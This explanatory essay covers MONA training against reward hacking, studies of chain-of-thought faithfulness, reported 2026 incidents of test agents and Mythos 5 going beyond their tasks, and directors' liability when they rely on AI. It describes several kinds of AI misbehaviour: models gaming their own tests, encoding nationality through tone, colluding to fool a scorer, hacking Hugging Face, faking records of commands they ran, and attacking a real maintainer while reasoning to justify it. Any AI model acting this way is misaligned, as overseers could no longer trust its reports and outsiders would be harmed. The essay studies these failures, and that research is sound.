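Farquhar and colleagues tried the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and used the same rewards for both training methods. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The program passed the model's tests but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The version trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the withheld ones.

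In another task, the model could appear to follow the right process without doing so. It had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. A second model deducted points for any hint of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

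With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored far above 0.4, though the second model found almost nothing wrong with its summaries. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. It was supposed to accept one Welsh teacher, and its summary described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the new summary emphasized how little money she had left over. Changing applicants' nationalities this way sharply reduced the model's score. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and the same change made little difference to its score.

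The deductions don't seem to explain why the model hid what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the deductions, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model still signaled nationality only through tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The last task was a simple grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to retrain an agent that had already learned to cheat every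 time, and it stopped cheating.

These results show that the method can work, but the researchers designed each task to contain a trick that would raise the AI's reward. The two language tasks had only two steps each, far fewer than most tasks companies give to agents.

### Keeping results out of the approval

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on the action's actual results. That rules out scoring a step by how often it leads to a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

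| What the approval is based on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task after this action | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent carries on | The agent can use only plans whose value the overseer can see |
| A forecast by a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may spot a hidden trick, expect it to earn a high reward, and so raise the approval |
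| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| The actual result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the overseer's own estimate of an action's usefulness, the second row, to be the best choice in many cases. They also tested approval that depends on a result. In the loan task, a fixed model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent went back to signaling nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to the signal.

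People can't rate millions of proposals, so developers would probably train a model to do much of the rating. Heath tried this in the camera game, using simple statistical models as overseers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment can't show whether a trained overseer would keep MONA safe.

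### Good ideas that nobody recognizes

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn. They also expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because it doesn't try to maximize total reward. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking. They intended it for far more capable systems, whose reward hacking people might not notice.

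Byrnes thinks an advanced AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature was used to temper the steel. An auditor might agree that the question sounds sensible, but perhaps a thousand others would sound equally sensible. Because the AI has learned only to pass the audit, the auditor would have to pick out the one question that advances the project, which could mean redoing much of the work. An auditor also can't tell whether an AI that asks to buy a $225 safety standard needs it or already has the information in it.

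However, an overseer doesn't have to think of a good plan to recognize one, and the agent can explain its proposal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA can do at least as well as an expert, as measured by reward. This holds if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, and the agent always takes the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval. The proof assumes that training is perfect and that the overseer estimates the expert's later reward accurately, which an auditor who doesn't understand the aircraft can't do.

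Overseers can also correct some of their mistakes. A reply in the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also titled *MONA*, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would waste some time but could still book the table.

### Proposals that only look good

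An agent trained on approval has a reason to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to become gradually more manipulative, and even false where the auditor can't check them. Karnofsky answers that misleading an auditor about one proposal won't lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tends to agree. But a company could still be misled into approving a bad $40 million purchase.

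Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, an agent can write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. They advise making steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and no single step could do unacceptable harm.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that judging in advance causes the problem. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer who couldn't see the products' full details. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had also seen a simulated result of the purchase. In one example, a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, which none of the products had. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did,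 while one trained with simulated results told the truth.

They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
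| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on results, even simulated ones, encourages multi-step tricks like the one in the loan task. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and help overseers catch false claims.

The feedback was flawed for different reasons in the two experiments. The simulated customer knew too little, and an overseer who checked the assistant's claims against the product details would have caught the lie before anyone bought anything. In the loan task, the measure of results rewarded decisions based on nationality. Simulated results are likely to help when the overseer is poorly informed but the measure of success is sound, while approval in advance looks safer when the overseer is well informed but the measure is faulty.

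### Hidden thinking and goals of its own

In Karnofsky's scheme, the agent may think for five hours before proposing an email. Byrnes at first thought that calling this "process-based" was "almost a shell game", because each proposal is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, so training on the proposals is outcome supervision of many short pieces of thinking. He later concluded that the scheme depends only on keeping the agent isolated and never rewarding it for real-world results, not on seeing its thinking. Ought would go further by dividing the work into pieces that people understand and limiting the computation that they can't inspect.

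Hidden thinking becomes more dangerous if the agent has goals of its own. An agent that can predict the results of its actions will be better at predicting what an auditor will approve. Byrnes therefore expects it to form preferences about the future, which could go unnoticed while they happen to earn approval. The agent might then propose a harmless-looking action that gives it a chance to escape control, and by then it would be too late for training to correct it. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than harm from training that rewards unintended results. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and warns that his criticisms may not apply to systems built on language models.

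Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also recognize that an agent might set up its own future success for reasons of its own, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so. They add that a series of steps that each look best to the overseer could lead to a harmful result by accident.

### Before the event and after it

Unlike the judges in *Van Gorkom*, an overseer who rates a proposal before anyone acts on it doesn't know the result, so hindsight bias can't affect the rating. Auditing proposals at random also avoids the skewed sample that courts see.

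But the overseer still reviews the merits of the agent's proposals, only in advance. An overseer who behaved like a Delaware court would approve almost any proposal that the agent had researched properly in good faith. The agent would then learn to do its research but not to draw good conclusions from it.

Directors also have other reasons to care about results, such as their reputations and the next board election. An agent trained only on approval has no such incentive. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. This employee has no reason to care whether anyone will read the email and reply, which even a lazy employee normally cares about.

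Developers can still look at results as long as they don't train on them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest a separate, high-quality evaluation to check whether MONA has produced a better agent than ordinary training. The food company could use its agent's purchase record to decide whether to keep the agent. But if the company tried hundreds of agents and kept the one with the highest profits, it would again be favoring any agent that had found a profitable trick.

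## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

A reviewer who defers to a documented process has to assume that the document describes the process. For an AI agent, much of that document is its reasoning trace. Experiments show that these traces often omit something that changed the model's answer.

### The stated reason and the real one

Suppose the food company's agent has to recommend one of two packaging firms, A or B. Its files include a note from the chief executive mentioning that he likes A. The agent always recommends A when the company runs it with the note and B when the company runs it without the note, so the note changed the recommendation. The table gives three reasons the agent might have written in its trace.

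| What the agent wrote | Plausible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers on time more often | Yes | No | No |
| The chief executive likes A, so I'll recommend A | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| The chief executive likes A, but I'm recommending it for its delivery record | Yes | No | Yes |

A trace is plausible if its reasons sound good, and faithful to the degree that it reports what actually determined the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) bases its definition of monitorability on how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. In the last row, the agent gives the wrong reason, but its trace shows that it had seen the note, so a reader can check whether the note mattered.

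A company needs only monitorable traces to catch its agent misbehaving, but it needs faithful traces to accept the agent's decisions because of the reasons behind them. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation to its trace, and from the trace to an outside monitor. The trace can misreport the computation, and the monitor can misread an accurate trace, so evidence that one link is sound doesn't show that the other is.

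### Planting a hint

It is hard to compare a trace with a model's internal computation directly, so researchers usually plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favors a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
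4. Check whether the model's trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Some hints were harmless, such as a user's own guess, and others were improper, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

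The Anthropic researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces, so someone reading the traces would almost always have missed the reward hacking.

Newer models do better on such tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The study doesn't cover the newest closed models.

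The figures depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. The grading method matters too. The 69.7% average comes from using a Claude Sonnet model to judge the traces, while a two-stage grading procedure gave 82.6%. The two methods also ranked two OLMo models in opposite order for faithfulness. The Sonnet judge gave the larger model 81.0% and the smaller one 56.9%, while the two-stage procedure gave them 71.9% and 80.2%.

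*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's remark might lead a model to examine one answer more closely, find a real argument for it, and report that argument accurately. Its trace would be incomplete but not false. That is a fair defense of the model, but the food company would still want to know that a passing remark from the chief executive had changed which firm the agent examined most closely.

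### Keeping traces readable

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalizing a model for writing bad intentions in its trace can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. Organizations encourage box-ticking in much the same way when they reward whatever the reviewer can see.

Korbak and colleagues warn that traces can be incomplete, but still think they are worth protecting. On a hard task, a model may need to write down intermediate steps, as a person needs paper for long multiplication, and a monitor can then read those steps. They recommend that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The argument is weaker for easy decisions, because an agent can favor the firm that the chief executive likes without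 writing down any steps.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that traces may become less useful. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble shaping their traces on purpose, which should make it harder for them to mislead a monitor. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic, having studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. More capable base models and some design changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

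Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model already does less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Faking a record for a reviewer who didn't exist

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' full reasoning traces.

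Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The task was impossible for many agents, which the test's designers hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and soon learned how to produce the right flags without doing the task.

They could have submitted those flags and passed, because the test used outcome review and OpenAI checked only the flag. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected process review, believing that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. So they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

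METR inferred these motives largely from the traces. It had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels carefully, but the agents' conduct supports them. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and before the attack most of their joint work was about fooling the scorer. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they had less reason to break in for the answers.

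The traces also show that agents often knew they were going beyond their task. One agent acknowledged this and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A Delaware court looking for conscious disregard of duty would rarely find such explicit evidence in a director's minutes.

The record of what the agents did was less trustworthy. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when something else had happened. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Yet the agents didn't seem to try to alter their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen that reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning traces. If so, the finding supports the advice not to train on them.

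People couldn't read so much material in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol's accounts often adopted the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Its searches found very little reasoning about avoiding detection by people, which could mean that the agents seldom thought about it, that they didn't write it down, or that Sol missed it.

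### Sixteen corrections

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July 2026, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

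In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. This appeared to be an honest mistake, and a reviewer who asked only whether the model had acted in good faith might have excused it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

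After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, including all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed that the maintainer was simulated, evidence that he was real should have made attacks less common. Sixteen additions of such evidence made no difference, so the stated reason may not have been why it attacked. Alternatively, the model may have kept the false belief while working on the task and judged the evidence better when asked directly. It sometimes still wrote during the task that the maintainer was simulated. In either case, neither the reason in its trace nor its answer to a direct question reliably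 predicted what it would do.

Mythos 5's arguments were also one-sided. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers. It took the file as a sign that the project was a planted target, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some mistakes in the other direction, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They think training may have encouraged this by rewarding completed tasks.

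Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or none in the others.

Bad reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor even if it accurately shows how the model decided. After a similar incident in its own testing, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

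The traces were still useful. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, although GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack. In the traces, GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not going through with an attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This difference matters to a company choosing between them, because GPT-5.5 might behave worse where the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models also often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, which makes their restraint less reassuring.

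### Traces and minutes

A company secretary usually writes the minutes after a board meeting, knowing that a court may read them, and the directors can correct them before approval. A model, by contrast, writes its trace before it acts. If its developers don't reward it for how the trace looks, it has less reason to write for a reviewer, which may be why METR found so many damaging admissions. A model can still learn to please a reader, though, and Mythos 5 wrote a poor justification that would have satisfied a monitor anyway.

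When minutes lack detail, a lawyer can question the directors. At the Disney trial, Raymond Watson testified about spreadsheets, although the committee's records didn't show that anyone had discussed them. The other side could challenge his account and compare it with what his colleagues remembered, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Questioning a model afterwards is less useful. A new session has no memory of the original decision beyond the records it receives, and the AISI replays show that a model's answers can differ sharply from its actions.

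A reviewer can, however, run a model again with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a board such as Trans Union's, whose directors can't be returned to 1980 and given a proper valuation to see whether they would still approve the sale. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 replays for each model. Such tests require access to the model, and METR couldn't run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. The model may also detect that the situation is artificial. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

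### When the trace doesn't mention the note

Suppose the food company thinks there is an even chance that the chief executive's note swayed its agent, and the agent's trace doesn't mention the note. How much should that reassure the company? Assume that an agent never mentions the note if the note didn't sway it. Bayes' rule then gives

probability that the note swayed the agent = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

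where d is the chance that an agent discloses such an influence when there is one.

| Disclosure rate taken from | d | Probability that the note swayed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Anthropic study | 25% | 43% |
| The average in *Lie to Me* | 69.7% | 23% |
| The best model in *Lie to Me* | 89.9% | 9% |

If the oldest model's reasoning doesn't mention the chief executive's preference, that is almost no evidence that the preference had no effect. The same omission by the best model is fairly reassuring, though disclosure rates measured on quiz questions may not hold for business decisions. An agent's statement that it followed the preference is much stronger evidence, because the agent has little reason to write this if it isn't true. Even so, the statement isn't conclusive, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

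A trace is better evidence of what an agent considered than of why it decided as it did. If the agent that investigated the $40 million supplier wrote down the date the main customer's contract would expire, and its log shows that it opened the contract, the company can be fairly sure the agent had that information. Trans Union's directors couldn't show even that they had comparable information about their price. To find out whether the date affected the agent's recommendation, the company would have to change the date and run the agent again.

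## Directors and developers who answer for an AI's decisions

An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so anyone who sues over its decisions will sue the people and companies behind it. Suppose the food company's agent lies to suppliers for a year to get lower prices. The directors never approved the lies and may never have heard of them. A shareholder who blames the board is complaining that it failed to notice the lies, and the business judgment rule doesn't cover that failure because it protects only decisions.

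### The duty to monitor

The second half of *Caremark* deals with losses caused by what Allen called "unconsidered inaction". Caremark had about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. Prosecutors said the company had paid one doctor more than $1.1 million to promote a growth hormone it sold, and the directors probably didn't know such details. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion didn't need to run "a corporate system of espionage".

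Allen accepted that directors may assume their employees are honest, but he thought they must also try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing problems to their attention. How detailed the system should be is itself a business judgment. Directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not trying to set up a reporting system. Caremark's board had an ethics manual, a hotline for reporting illegal conduct and an outside audit that had found no material weaknesses. Allen considered the claims extremely weak, despite the size of the company's loss.

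The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases they must know they are neglecting their duties. AmSouth's board had a compliance department and received regular reports, so the claim failed. The court treated knowing neglect as disloyalty, so charter clauses that excuse careless directors don't cover it.

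For years shareholders almost never won such cases. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit over Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the shareholder who sued, tests had repeatedly found listeria in the plants over the previous two years, and managers knew. The board's minutes showed no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

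Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead anyway. The manuals and inspections showed what managers and regulators had done, but not that the directors had tried to oversee the company's most important risk themselves. The case later settled for $60 million.

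In *Where is the Care in Caremark?*, Kershaw (2025) calls the good-faith standard "exceptionally undemanding". A director can meet it by doing whatever she honestly thinks is enough, so it gives her no guidance on what she ought to do. He argues that in *Marchand* and several later cases, courts have gone back, without saying so, to asking what people would expect a board in that position to do. He wants them to admit this and openly apply a standard of gross negligence. Most Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages for gross negligence, so the change could hurt shareholders by making directors less likely to pay.

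The duty to monitor mainly concerns lawbreaking. In the Citigroup case, Chandler dismissed the claim that the directors should have noticed the danger of subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. The food company's directors therefore face more legal risk from an agent that deceives suppliers than from one that buys badly. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, so if the directors of a company that develops AI agents had no regular way of hearing that agents had escaped from a test, its shareholders may be able to make much the same complaint as Blue Bell's did.

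### Directors who follow an AI's advice

Now suppose the board does decide to buy the supplier for $40 million, but because an AI recommended it. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from the company's own staff, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Germany's highest civil court held in 2011 that directors must also check whether an outside expert's advice is plausible.

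Langenbucher (2024) explains in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* why these rules don't fit AI neatly. Directors can ask a human expert for reasons and compare the answer with their own experience. An AI that predicts the price of a new share issue might rely on the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange, and even a list of the factors it used may not explain why they matter. She adds that language models only appear to hold a conversation. Models now produce far more fluent explanations of their behavior, but the replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's answers can still differ from what it does.

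In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) disagrees with some German scholars who conclude that directors who use an AI they can't explain have given up their authority. She points out that few directors know how a pocket calculator works either. Her main example is a drug company whose board is deciding whether to fund research based on the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI that works out the shapes of proteins. The chance that a prediction is wrong is an ordinary business risk. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to check them, but not how AlphaFold made them.

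Her other example is a bank that lets an opaque AI approve loans. The AI may infer applicants' sex from their first names, even if it was designed to ignore sex. Directors aren't allowed to weigh the risk of illegal discrimination against the expected profit, because obeying the law isn't a matter of business judgment. Langenbucher therefore suggests that judges examine a decision more closely when it concerns legal compliance, and when the directors have left more of it to someone or something else.

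| Type of decision | Directors mostly decide for themselves | Directors mostly rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Low scrutiny (research based on AlphaFold) | Medium scrutiny |
| Legal compliance | Medium scrutiny | High scrutiny (loans approved by an opaque AI) |

The purchase of the supplier belongs in the top right cell. The table shows how closely a judge should look, but Langenbucher leaves the details of what to look for to later research.

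Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could rely on Australia's business judgment rule (Bell, 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a published lecture). The rule requires a rational belief in the decision, and that belief must be the director's own. It must rest on some reasoning, even if the reasoning isn't convincing. A director who follows an AI blindly may not have made a conscious decision.

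Two other protections in Australian law are of little help. Directors can delegate their powers only to a person, not to an AI. They can rely on advice from employees and experts, but only after assessing it independently, which Bell thinks is difficult if nobody can find out how an AI reached its conclusion.

An Australian director who loses the protection of the business judgment rule isn't automatically liable, because the court must still decide whether he took reasonable care. But Australian companies can't exempt directors from liability to the company, whereas a Delaware director who carelessly approved an AI's choice would usually owe nothing.

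Bell thinks directors could lose the protection of the business judgment rule because an AI is opaque, while Langenbucher treats opacity as one more uncertainty for directors to weigh. They may disagree less than it seems. Suppose a director says that the AI's last 200 forecasts about suppliers were right 90% of the time. That record is a reason to trust the AI, even though the director has no idea how it works. It might satisfy both Bell and Langenbucher, provided the director also considered whether this purchase resembled the earlier ones.

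Both would object to a board that gave up its freedom to decide. Bell's example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm whose board agreed not to make any investment unless an algorithm called Vital supported it. This effectively gave Vital a veto, although it had no vote.

### Is it careless not to ask an AI?

Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that directors who decide without AI may come to count as uninformed. Not using AI will become harder to justify as it gets cheaper and more accurate. A board in Trans Union's position could now get a rough valuation from a language model well before a Sunday deadline.

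Helleringer and Möslein don't want directors to consult AI about everything. AI works best where there is plenty of relevant past data, and it is much less useful in an unprecedented political crisis. They report that even in hiring executives, predictions leave 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. They also cite research suggesting that people find it hard to combine AI advice with their own reasoning and tend to rely on the advice completely, especially when a question involves many numbers. A duty to consult AI could therefore produce more of the directors Bell is worried about. Helleringer and Möslein recommend training, but that may not be enough.

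Bell partly agrees with them. He thinks directors may increasingly benefit from checking their conclusions with a suitable AI, particularly when there is a lot of data to analyze. But boards often have to decide quickly, and he thinks a duty to search every possible source of information would be too strict. Such a duty would also encourage boards to comply only as a formality, for example by running each purchase through a model and filing the answer without reading it.

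The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that provide or use AI, not their directors as such. For high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, it requires companies to assess risks, keep records and have people oversee the system. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) expect judges to start looking for similar precautions before they defer to a board, even in countries where the Act doesn't apply. A board might have to show how it discussed the AI's output, who would report strange results, and whether anyone disagreed with the AI.

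Montagnani and Passador base this prediction partly on Delaware cases in which boards relied on financial advisers with conflicts of interest and failed to question them properly. They also see a danger that oversight will produce records without judgment, which they describe with Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification". They think courts should defer to directors only if the AI helps them judge and doesn't judge for them.

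It may be hard to tell the difference from one file, so a judge could also check how often the directors rejected the AI's advice or changed the terms, as with any suspected box-ticking. Langenbucher's pharmaceutical board would probably meet Montagnani and Passador's condition, since AlphaFold can suggest a line of research but the directors have to decide what that research is worth.

### When other people bear the loss

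The business judgment rule governs what directors owe their own company. If an AI harms someone outside the company, that person can sue the company under ordinary negligence law or ask the state to enforce a statute. The reasons for deferring to directors don't apply to these claims, because outsiders didn't choose the directors and don't share the profit when a risk pays off.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to isolate its tests from the internet, which would remove a 5% chance of $100 million in damage to other companies. The expected damage is $5 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if the developer never had to pay for the damage, its shareholders would be $2 million better off without the precaution. Loyal and well-informed directors might therefore skip it, and a court that deferred to them would leave the victims to bear any loss. Negligence law makes the developer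 pay if it failed to take reasonable care, which gives its shareholders a reason to want the precaution.

California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

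California relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a company can break it without meaning to. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and courts applying it may weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, which is a form of merits review. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

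Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Because the known damage to Hugging Face was limited, the case depends less on that damage than on how OpenAI ran its tests. Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's safety process. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. A documented process can therefore count against a company that doesn't follow it, because the documents show which dangers the company knew about and what it promised to do.

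The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. California may not need to prove which. The difference would matter if shareholders sued the directors under *Caremark*, because directors could be liable for bad faith if they ignored warnings but probably not if they merely missed them.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also cites its actions since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. These steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes, but they can't show that OpenAI was careful in July.

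Following common industry practice is also not a complete defense to negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand, who had been lenient with a company director in 1924, held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

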